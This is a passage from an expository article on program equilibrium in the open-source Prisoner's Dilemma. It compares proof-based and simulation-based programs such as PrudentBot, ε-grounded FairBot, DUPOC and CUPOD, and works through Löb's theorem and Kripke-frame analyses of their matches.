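| **FairBot** | cooperates, cooperates: 3, 3 | cooperates, cooperates: 3, 3 |
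| **PrudentBot** | cooperates, cooperates: 3, 3 | cooperates, cooperates: 3, 3 |

Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason as two FairBots, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

### Why the DefectBot check uses PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot ran both checks in PA. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that requires assuming PA is consistent. So FairBot and copies of PrudentBot would both fail the DefectBot check. PrudentBot would still beat CooperateBot, but it would no longer cooperate with FairBot or its own copies, as it was designed to do.

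Running both checks in PA+1 doesn't work either. The program would defect against DefectBot because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but proving that no such proof exists takes PA+2. The program therefore couldn't prove in PA+1 that its own copy defects against DefectBot, so it would still cooperate with FairBot but not with its copy. The DefectBot check needs to use a stronger system than the cooperation check.

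PrudentBots by different authors can also fail to cooperate with each other. Two of them cooperate if and only if each one's DefectBot check uses a system that can prove the consistency of the system in the other's cooperation check. For example, a PrudentBot that uses PA for its cooperation check and PA+1 for its DefectBot check doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. Both then defect and get 1. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different systems.

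In the comments on his post, LaVictoire says he would submit a PrudentBot that uses PA for the cooperation check and PA+N for the DefectBot check, for some large N. With N = 100, this bot cooperates with the standard PrudentBot and even with one that uses PA+99 for the cooperation check and PA+1000 for the DefectBot check.

A larger N also lets PrudentBot cooperate with other kinds of opponents. A FairBot that looks for its proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but proving this takes PA+2. The standard PrudentBot, with N = 1, therefore defects against it, and both players get 1 instead of 3. The same happens with the program from *Is there only one FairBot?* that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. With N = 2 or more, PrudentBot cooperates with both.

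Barasz and colleagues note that raising N doesn't make PrudentBot less safe. Its safety depends only on the cooperation check, which still uses PA. If PA+N proved something false, PrudentBot would at worst make a wrong decision about CooperateBot-like programs, for example by cooperating with one and getting 3 instead of 4.

### Does PrudentBot always do at least as well as FairBot?

Arbital's *Modal combat*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. This holds against the four opponents in the table but not in general. The FairBot that uses PA+1 is a counterexample for the standard PrudentBot.

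TitForTatBot, which plays whatever move its opponent plays against CooperateBot, is a counterexample for every N. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates too, and both players get 3. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, and both players get 1.

Whether PrudentBot or FairBot earns more depends on the opponents. PrudentBot earns 1 point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 points less against each opponent that cooperates with FairBot but not with PrudentBot. If 10% of opponents were CooperateBots and 5% were TitForTatBots, and the two programs did equally well against the rest, they would tie. When a commenter raised a family of programs like TitForTatBot, LaVictoire replied that he was fine with defecting against them because he expected CooperateBots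 to be more common. The theorems don't settle which is more common, so his expectation is a guess.

### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third program

Barasz and colleagues proved that a program can't do without checking how its opponent treats DefectBot, even when DefectBot isn't playing. The check seems roundabout, and they had expected that a cleverly built program could avoid it.

Their theorem, Theorem 4.10, is about programs that decide only by what PA can prove about how the opponent treats *them*. They call these modal agents of rank 0. FairBot has rank 0, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also asks about DefectBot. The theorem is:

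*If X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.*

To prove it, let p be the statement "the opponent cooperates with X". X cooperates if and only if a formula φ(p) is true. The formula can use p only inside statements about what PA proves. For FairBot, φ(p) is □p.

1. Against CooperateBot, p is "CooperateBot cooperates with X". PA proves p from CooperateBot's code.
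2. Against FairBot, p is "FairBot cooperates with X". By FairBot's definition, this is equivalent to "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot".
3. We assumed that PA does prove that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check that proof, so it proves p in this case too.
4. PA therefore proves p against both opponents. Since φ depends only on what PA proves about p, it gives the same result both times. X cooperates with FairBot, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

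Once X provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot is as certain to cooperate with X as CooperateBot is. The two opponents differ in how they would treat a program that defects, which X never checks.

By the same theorem, if a rank 0 program defects against CooperateBot, PA doesn't prove that the program cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects against it. A program that looks only at how its opponent acts toward it must therefore choose between the fourth point from defecting against CooperateBot and cooperation with FairBot.

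Programs that compare source code fall outside the theorem. Such a program could follow FairBot's rule but defect whenever the opponent's source code is exactly CooperateBot's. It would cooperate with FairBot and score 4 against CooperateBot. But it would cooperate with a CooperateBot that had an added comment, because, like CliqueBot, it relies on an exact text match.

### Programs that try to do without DefectBot

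People on forums have nevertheless proposed several rank 0 replacements for PrudentBot. One defects if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that its move will match its opponent's. It cooperates with its copies, because identical programs make identical moves, and defects against CooperateBot. But FairBot defects against this program, by Theorem 4.10.

Its proposer replied that FairBot may be at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everybody, so defecting against it would be right. The proposed program would defect in that case, and FairBot doesn't cooperate with it because PA can't prove its own consistency. LaVictoire answered that his intuition still strongly favored programs that cooperate with FairBot. FairBot's refusal follows mechanically from its rule, so the proposed program doesn't get the 3 points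 even if the refusal is unfair.

A second round of proposals came in 2026, in the comments on the forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. One commenter complained that the choice of DefectBot "seems a little hacked". A player really wants to know whether the opponent will defect against *the player's own program* if that program defects.

The complaint has some force, because DefectBot is a stand-in, and an opponent can treat a stand-in differently from the real player. Suppose a program defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program. PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3, when it could have got 4 by defecting. Or suppose a program cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and otherwise plays like FairBot. PrudentBot defects against it, and both players get 1 instead of 3. But neither program exploits PrudentBot, because PrudentBot checks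 that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself. TitForTatBot's failure is much worse, because its safety depends on a stand-in.

The commenter proposed SharkBot as a replacement. SharkBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves "if PA proves that SharkBot cooperates, then the opponent cooperates".
- PA does *not* prove "PA proves that SharkBot defects, and the opponent cooperates anyway".

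The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and FairBot, and that it defects against CooperateBot and more of the other careless programs than PrudentBot does. SharkBot only looks at how the opponent treats SharkBot, though, so Theorem 4.10 rules out this combination. Playing out the match with FairBot, with no limit on proof length, gives an even worse result:

1. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that SharkBot cooperates, so the first condition holds.
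2. For the second condition to fail, PA would have to prove that SharkBot provably defects and that FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if SharkBot provably cooperates. So PA would have to prove that it proves both, which means proving its own inconsistency. PA doesn't prove this, so the condition holds, and SharkBot cooperates.
3. FairBot needs a PA proof that SharkBot cooperates. Such a proof would have to show that PA does *not* prove something, which PA can't show. So FairBot defects.

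SharkBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 4, so SharkBot is exploitable. It also defects against a copy of itself, because it could cooperate there only if PA proved that it does, and the second condition makes that impossible.

Another commenter preferred SharkBot because it loses less when it runs out of time. PrudentBot defects if it can't finish proving that its opponent is a conditional cooperator, and it loses 2 points if the opponent is one. SharkBot cooperates unless it has proved that it can get away with defecting, so it loses only 1 point if it runs out of time against a CooperateBot. This is a sensible reason to want SharkBot's default, but it is hard for other programs to prove things about a program that cooperates because a search failed, and its partners need those proofs.

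The post suggested a different replacement, based on James Payor's condition for cooperating. This program cooperates if PA proves both "if PA proves that I cooperate, then the opponent cooperates" and "if PA proves that I defect, then the opponent defects". This seems to state PrudentBot's purpose directly, but the author later found what he called a seemingly fatal problem. Against FairBot, the statement about defecting is true only if PA is consistent, so PA can't prove it, and the program and FairBot defect against each other. He said this gave him some intuition for why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

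Using PA+1 to prove the statement about defecting would restore cooperation with FairBot, but by Theorem 4.10 the program must then also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once the program provably cooperates, PA+1 proves that PA doesn't prove that it defects. The statement "if PA proves that I defect, then the opponent defects" is then true because its "if" part is false, whatever the opponent would have done. DefectBot avoids this problem because it actually defects, so there is a fact about how the opponent treats it. That is a good reason to test opponents on *some* program that defects, even if the choice of DefectBot in particular is arbitrary.

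Other tests might be less arbitrary. One reply in the thread suggests checking whether the opponent defects against at least one program. Among their open problems, Barasz and colleagues list a related program that cooperates if it can prove that the opponent is unexploitable and cooperates in return. Both tests quantify over all programs, so they go beyond the logic that makes PrudentBot's matches easy to compute.

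## The case for accepting a small risk of exploitation

FairBot and PrudentBot defect against opponents they can't prove anything about, including some that would have cooperated in return. A third approach is for a program to run its opponent and copy the opponent's move. To avoid running forever, such a program must occasionally cooperate with an opponent it hasn't checked, which lets defectors profit. Supporters of this approach argue that the program's author can make the loss as small as they like, and that in return the program cooperates with opponents that can be run even though nobody can analyse them.

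### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that does this, called ε-grounded FairBot. Its author picks a small probability ε (epsilon), such as 0.1 or 0.01. Given the code of an opponent X, the program does the following:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at X.
2. Otherwise it runs X, with the code of ε-grounded FairBot as X's input, and makes the move that X makes.

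Step 2 alone is MirrorBot, which never finishes against a copy of itself. Step 1 prevents this. Suppose two copies, A and B, meet and ε is 0.1. A has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A again, and so on. The chance that none of the first n runs cooperates immediately is 0.9^n, which is about 0.5% for n = 50 and approaches zero as n grows, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1.

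The last run in the chain cooperates. Each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, all the way back to A, so A always cooperates, however long the chain. B starts its own chain and cooperates for the same reason, so both players get 3. Only one of the two programs needs to sometimes cooperate outright. For example, a MirrorBot facing ε-grounded FairBot also finishes and cooperates, because the chain can stop whenever it is ε-grounded FairBot's turn.

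Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that ends the chain corresponds to the first round.

Like MirrorBot, ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent X against itself rather than a stand-in, so an attacker can't write a program that cooperates in the test and defects in the match. Differences between the two programs' source code don't matter either, since ε-grounded FairBot responds only to the opponent's moves.

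### What outright cooperation costs

Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε, which gets it 0. Otherwise it runs DefectBot, copies its defection and gets 1, so it averages 1 − ε. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.9 and DefectBot averages 1.3.

No opponent can do more damage than DefectBot. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 3, so a player who cooperates with probability a against an opponent who cooperates with probability b gets 1 − a + 3b on average. Let p be the probability that X cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the averages are:

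- **ε-grounded FairBot:** 1 − ε + (2 + ε)p
- **X:** 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff is lowest when p is 0, where it equals 1 − ε. An opponent can exploit the program in a single match, but on average the program loses at most ε compared with mutual defection.

If ε is below 2/3, the term 2 − 3ε in X's average payoff is positive, so X does best by always cooperating and gets 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, X gets 3 whatever it does. If ε is larger, X does better by defecting. At ε = 0.8, for example, DefectBot gets 3.4. Oesterheld states in his 2022 note that two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium if neither one's ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one ε is above zero. The limit is 2/3 because, compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives a player 2 more and defecting against a cooperator gives 3 more.

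This partly answers the worry that a rule some defectors can exploit makes it worthwhile to submit defectors. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot's author gets 1.03 instead of 1, but could have gotten 3 by submitting a program that cooperates.

The bound holds only on average, and an opponent that acts at random can exploit ε-grounded FairBot with probability greater than ε. Suppose X flips a fair coin to choose its move. The coin flips in the simulation and the real match are independent, so with ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates while X defects in 27.5% of matches. But X cooperates while ε-grounded FairBot defects in 22.5% of matches, and ε-grounded FairBot averages 1.95, well above 0.9. X averages 2.15, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

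A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which contains (1 − ε)/ε runs on average when two copies meet:

| ε | ε-grounded FairBot against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff | Average simulations per program when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 999 |

Filan (2026), in *49*, an interview with Oesterheld, calls this wasteful because the two programs keep simulating each other without producing any new information, whereas the effort DUPOC needs to cooperate with its copy doesn't depend on any such probability. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random once, work out that every step copies a cooperation, and return "cooperate" without running the simulations. This would only help against opponents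 whose code the compiler recognises, so it requires a little of the analysis that simulation was meant to avoid.

An author with a strict time limit has to accept more exploitation. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. If a limit allowed 100 nested simulations, a program with ε = 0.1 would exceed it against a copy of itself about once in 40,000 matches, while a program with ε = 0.01 would exceed it in about 36% of matches.

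Even so, the loss is small compared with the gains that proof search can miss. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 gets 0.01 less than DUPOC against each DefectBot, but 2 more against each opponent that returns cooperation but whose code resists proof, such as a large neural network. If the two programs do equally well against all other opponents, the ε-grounded FairBot has the higher total payoff when there is more than one such opponent for every 200 DefectBots.

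### How far simulation reaches

Replacing "copy the opponent's last move" with any other reaction to that move gives a program for other games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out which outcomes programs of this kind can support. The main restriction on Oesterheld's original design is that each run can start only about one simulation. If each run started two with probability 1 − ε, it would start 2 − 2ε new runs on average (1.8 for ε = 0.1), and the expected number of runs would grow without end.

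This causes trouble when there are three players. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or do the reverse. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everybody gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11. To deter this, player 1 must take 3 from player 2 and player 3 must also defect, which leaves player 2 with 5.

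Player 1's program therefore needs to determine who defected first. It could pick one of the other two players at random and simulate only that player. But if it finds that player 2 defects, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for defecting in a nested simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list starts with 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05. The count is 2, so the program acts as if two rounds of a repeated game had already happened. To find out what happened in them, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened lists. Without the first number the count is 1, and without the first two it is 0. A program with a count of 0 moves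 immediately. Each nested simulation has a lower count, so the simulations can't go on forever.

There can still be a huge number of runs. If at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the runs are duplicates, so if the program stores each result and reuses it, the average running time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

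The outcomes these programs can support depend on whether the players share random numbers. If all players receive the same list, the programs can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. If each player has a private list, the programs can't support all of these outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based program can support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

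In an example with three pirates, each gets 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. One pirate switches to a program that defects three quarters of the time. The other two simulate this program with their own random numbers, so they learn that it sometimes defects, but not whether it is defecting in the real match. As a result, they often punish it at the wrong time, and the defecting pirate averages more than 10 gold pieces.

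In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, each player's move adds fixed amounts to the two payoffs, whatever the other player does, so whether a punishment coincides with the defection doesn't affect the average payoffs. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough in all games with this property, including the three-player example in which player 1 does the punishing.

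### Cooperating by default

A program can also risk exploitation by cooperating by default. CUPOD(k), which Critch and colleagues define alongside DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it.

With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. With k = 1 billion, it finds a proof that DefectBot will defect, so it defects too and both players get 1.

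CUPOD defects only if it has proved that the opponent defects, and its proofs are never wrong, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. DUPOC's guarantee is instead that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CUPOD therefore looks like the nicer program, and Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

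But two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. The argument is the same as for two DUPOCs, with "cooperates" and "defects" exchanged. A short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so by Critch's version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Both copies find it and defect, so each player gets 1. Löb's theorem applies whether or not the outcome is good for the players, so copies of DUPOC, which search for a proof of cooperation, cooperate, and copies of CUPOD, which search for a proof of defection, defect.

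With a very small k, by contrast, both searches fail and the two CUPODs cooperate. Critch and colleagues infer that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection, and that they may start to defect if they reveal their inner workings to each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution that expects to become transparent in this way should first adopt a rule more like DUPOC's.

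A similar program even exploits CooperateBot. DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent", looks for a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues claimed that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, but Duclaux and colleagues refute this using Löb's theorem. If DIMCID defects, the statement it is trying to prove is true because its "if" part is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects could therefore be extended into a proof of that statement, which would make DIMCID defect. So for large k the proof exists even though CooperateBot never defects, and DIMCID gets 4 while CooperateBot gets 0.

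### Why DUPOC exploits CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) exploits CUPOD(k) when k is large, but left it as an open problem. They point out a gap in a symmetry argument for the conjecture. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, but it doesn't exchange the two words inside the proof checker that both programs use. If the proof system represented cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a fact about defection might take a few more characters to prove than the corresponding fact about cooperation. With a limit on proof length, that could change the result.

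Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, one symbol for each move, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They also include the axiom with the two symbols exchanged, so that exchanging them in a proof never requires an extra line. If a statement has a proof of at most k characters in this system, so does the statement with the two moves exchanged. They call this exchange *transposition*.

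The result for DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) then follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose DUPOC finds a proof of at most k characters that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC.
2. Exchange the two moves everywhere in this proof, including in the code of the programs it describes. CUPOD becomes DUPOC and DUPOC becomes CUPOD, so the result is an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD.
3. This is exactly the kind of proof that CUPOD looks for. CUPOD finds it and defects.
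4. But DUPOC had a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. This is a contradiction, so DUPOC finds no proof and defects.
5. If CUPOD found a proof that DUPOC defects, exchanging the moves would give DUPOC the proof that it doesn't have. So CUPOD finds no proof either, and it cooperates.

DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0 for every k. DUPOC defects, but CUPOD never finds a proof of this. One could prove it by checking that no string of up to k characters proves that CUPOD cooperates, but such a proof doesn't fit into k characters. Raising k for both programs doesn't help CUPOD, because it makes DUPOC's search longer as well. Duclaux and colleagues proved this result for their own proof system, so it may not hold in a system that treats the two moves differently.

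The programmer who writes ε-grounded FairBot chooses how often it cooperates without checking, and it loses at most ε on average to any opponent. CUPOD's programmer has no such control, because any opponent whose defection is hard enough to prove gets a payoff of 4 against CUPOD every time. Even an honest program like DUPOC exploits CUPOD this way without being designed to.

The two lenient programs do cooperate with each other. CUPOD defects only if it can prove that ε-grounded FairBot defects against it. It finds no such proof, because ε-grounded FairBot always has a chance ε of cooperating outright, so CUPOD cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CUPOD's cooperation, and both players get 3. The small chance of unconditional cooperation prevents the self-fulfilling proof that makes two CUPODs defect. It wouldn't prevent it if, for example, CUPOD needed only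 a proof that its opponent defects with probability at least 0.9, and ε were 0.1. If CUPOD defected, ε-grounded FairBot would defect with probability 0.9, so by Löb's theorem CUPOD would find its proof and defect.

### Four programs that cooperate with one another

If programmers choose different methods for deciding whom to trust, their programs might fail to cooperate with each other even though each cooperates with copies of itself. In a 2022 note on this problem, Oesterheld found that DUPOC, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, and that any two of them form a program equilibrium.

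DUPOC cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot by an argument that uses Löb's theorem:

1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates, by DUPOC's definition.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
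4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and so does ε-grounded FairBot.

The match with CIMCIC is simpler and doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does, and ε-grounded FairBot's code makes this true, as in step 2. According to Oesterheld, the two programs are compatible because ε-grounded FairBot makes the same move as its opponent, so playing against it is like playing against one's own copy.

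Both arguments require proofs about a program that acts at random. Oesterheld handles this by treating the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof then has to cover only two cases, strings that start with three zeros and strings that don't.

When ε-grounded FairBot meets DUPOC, it usually has to run DUPOC to copy its move, so it has to wait for DUPOC's proof search to end even though it searches for no proof itself.

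### When PrudentBot's test is too strict

The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot finds no such proof and defects, however small ε is. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ (theta), a threshold that PrudentBot's author picks. His version keeps the cooperation check.

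ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes this check if θ ≤ 1 − ε. The rest of the match then goes as it does with DUPOC, and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld's theorem about the four programs therefore has two conditions, that ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and that θ is at most 1 − ε.

Suppose one author picks θ = 0.95 for PrudentBot and another picks ε = 0.1 for ε-grounded FairBot, both of which look like cautious choices. ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, which is below 0.95, so PrudentBot defects against it. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright 10% of the time and otherwise runs PrudentBot and copies its defection. PrudentBot averages 1.3 and ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.9, the same payoffs as when DefectBot plays ε-grounded FairBot.

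This false refusal of a conditional cooperator leaves both players worse off. If θ had been 0.9, each would have received 3, which is 1.7 more than PrudentBot's player gets and 2.1 more than the other player gets. PrudentBot's player gains a little from the outright cooperation, but far less than it would have gained from mutual cooperation.

Either program's author could have prevented this. PrudentBot's author could lower θ to 1/3, and PrudentBot would then cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot for every ε up to the limit of 2/3. It would still defect against CooperateBot, which defects against DefectBot with probability 0 and so fails the test for any θ above 0. Lowering θ doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because it doesn't change the cooperation check, but PrudentBot would also cooperate with some programs that often cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot's author could instead lower ε to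 0.05, which would satisfy even θ = 0.95 but would lengthen the average chain of simulations between two copies of FairBot from 9 to 19.

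## Can a program be both unexploitable and fully inclusive?

Every unexploitable program described so far refuses some opponents that would have cooperated with it. Whether a program can avoid this without becoming exploitable depends on which opponents it is supposed to cooperate with. No program that always halts can cooperate with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it, and several weaker requirements are also impossible to meet. But a program can cooperate with every design on a suitable list that its author draws up in advance.

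### Matching every opponent's move

Suppose we want a program X that cooperates with every opponent that cooperates with X, and defects against every opponent that defects. Such a program would make neither error. If X always produces a move, anyone can write an opponent that X gets wrong. Call this opponent the *contrarian*. It does the following:

1. It runs X, with the contrarian's own code as X's input.
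2. It makes the opposite of X's move.

The contrarian can get its own code the same way CliqueBot does. If X cooperates with the contrarian, the contrarian defects and exploits X. If X defects, the contrarian cooperates, so X has defected against a program that cooperates with it.

An unexploitable X must therefore defect against the contrarian. DUPOC does this because it can't find a proof that the contrarian cooperates. If it found one, it would cooperate, the contrarian would then defect, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So DUPOC defects and the contrarian cooperates.

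This mistake doesn't hurt DUPOC's player, who gets 4 while the contrarian's author gets 0. That author would have got 1 by submitting DefectBot, so nobody who expects cautious opponents has a reason to submit a contrarian. The contrarian shows that no program that always halts can classify every opponent correctly, but not that an unexploitable program must lose points.

The argument also needs X to halt, because if X runs forever against the contrarian, the contrarian waits forever for X's move. Suppose a program that never halts counts as defecting. MirrorBot, which runs its opponent and copies the result, then makes the same move as every opponent that doesn't act at random. This includes the contrarian, since neither program halts when they play each other. MirrorBot therefore meets the requirement, but two MirrorBots also never halt against each other. Both count as defecting, which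 is still a match, and they get only 1 each.

Programs that act at random match their opponents only on average. When ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 plays the contrarian, the simulations end with probability 1. FairBot cooperates about 53% of the time and gets an average payoff of 1.89, while the contrarian cooperates about 47% of the time and gets 2.11.

Rice's theorem sets a similar limit, but it covers opponents that might run forever, while the contrarian halts whenever X does. An observer could run the whole match and see what the contrarian does. X can't use this information, because the contrarian's move depends on X's.

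Stronger axioms don't remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues mention the statement that PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω combines the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on. No PA+n can prove this statement. Assuming all these axioms are true, an agent that cooperates if and only if the statement is true will cooperate with everybody. But for every n, a FairBot that uses PA+n defects against it. This agent exists only as a formula, since no program can check infinitely many proofs for a contradiction and then move.

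### Cooperating with every well-behaved program

The contrarian is built only to contradict X, just as an opponent that cooperates with every program except X is built only to punish X. So it seems fairer to require only that X reach mutual cooperation with every opponent that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. Mutual cooperation with such an opponent is always possible, because a copy of that opponent would achieve it.

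CliqueBot meets both conditions, and so does CliqueBot with an added comment. X can achieve mutual cooperation with either one only by having exactly the same text. It can't match both, so it gets 1 against at least one of them, where a copy of that program would have got 3.

Adding different comments to CliqueBot's source code produces any number of distinct CliqueBots, each of which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. So a program can reach mutual cooperation with at most one of them, and only by being that CliqueBot, in which case it cooperates with no other program. Better analysis of opponents doesn't help. FairBot correctly defects against CliqueBot, since CliqueBot defects against it, and FairBot's player could have done better only by submitting a different program.

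### Programs that judge only behavior

CliqueBot causes this trouble because it reacts to its opponent's text. Modal agents instead decide by what PA can prove about how the opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler modal agents. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that provably behave identically. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with its copy and defects against the commented version.

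But no unexploitable modal agent reaches mutual cooperation with every other unexploitable modal agent either. Barasz and colleagues argue this using a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K. WaitFairBot-K cooperates if both of these are true:

- PA+K is consistent.
- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot-K.

Because of the second condition, WaitFairBot-K is unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot-K once K is large enough. Every unexploitable agent defects against DefectBot, so the claim implies that no unexploitable modal agent reaches mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot. The paper only sketches the proof, in a footnote, because the full version took up too much space.

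### WaitFairBot-0

The case K = 0 shows how this works, though the calculations here are not from the paper. PA+0 is PA, so WaitFairBot-0 cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

PA is consistent, so the first condition seems to make no difference. It matters to opponents that want a proof, though. If PA proved that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't. In a match with FairBot:

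1. FairBot looks for a PA proof that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates. There isn't one, so FairBot defects.
2. WaitFairBot-0 looks for a PA proof that FairBot cooperates. FairBot defects and PA proves only true statements, so WaitFairBot-0 defects too.

Both players get 1. This refusal is costly, because WaitFairBot-0 does cooperate with some programs, such as CooperateBot.

A FairBot that looks for its proofs in PA+1 does better:

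1. Suppose PA+1 proves that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates with this FairBot. Then FairBot cooperates, and PA proves that it does, because PA can check the proof.
2. This meets WaitFairBot-0's second condition. The first condition is an axiom of PA+1. So PA+1 proves "if PA+1 proves that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates, then it cooperates".
3. Löb's theorem also holds for PA+1, so PA+1 proves that WaitFairBot-0 cooperates.
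4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. WaitFairBot-0 cooperates too, and each player gets 3.

But the standard PrudentBot defects against this FairBot, because PrudentBot would need PA+2 to prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore gains one partner and loses another when it moves from PA to PA+1.

### Checking the matches in stages

Logicians can check results like these with a Kripke frame, which here is a row of stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement is true or false at each stage. "PA proves p" is true at a stage exactly when p is true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so "PA proves p" is true there for every p, even a contradiction. So "PA is consistent" is false at stage 0 and true at every later stage.

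For statements about matches between modal agents, the stages give three results:

- PA proves the statement if it is true at every stage.
- PA+n proves the statement if it is true at every stage from n on.
- The statement is actually true if it is true from some stage on.

Here are the moves at each stage, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The last column gives the actual outcome.

| Match | Program | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
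|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot (PA) against WaitFairBot-0 | FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| | WaitFairBot-0 | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot (PA+1) against WaitFairBot-0 | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| | WaitFairBot-0 | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot (PA+1) against PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | D |
| | PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| WaitFairBot-0 against its copy | Both | D | D | D | D |

For example, FairBot (PA) cooperates at a stage if WaitFairBot-0 cooperates at every earlier stage. No stage comes before 0, so FairBot cooperates at stage 0. At stage 1 it defects, because WaitFairBot-0 defected at stage 0.

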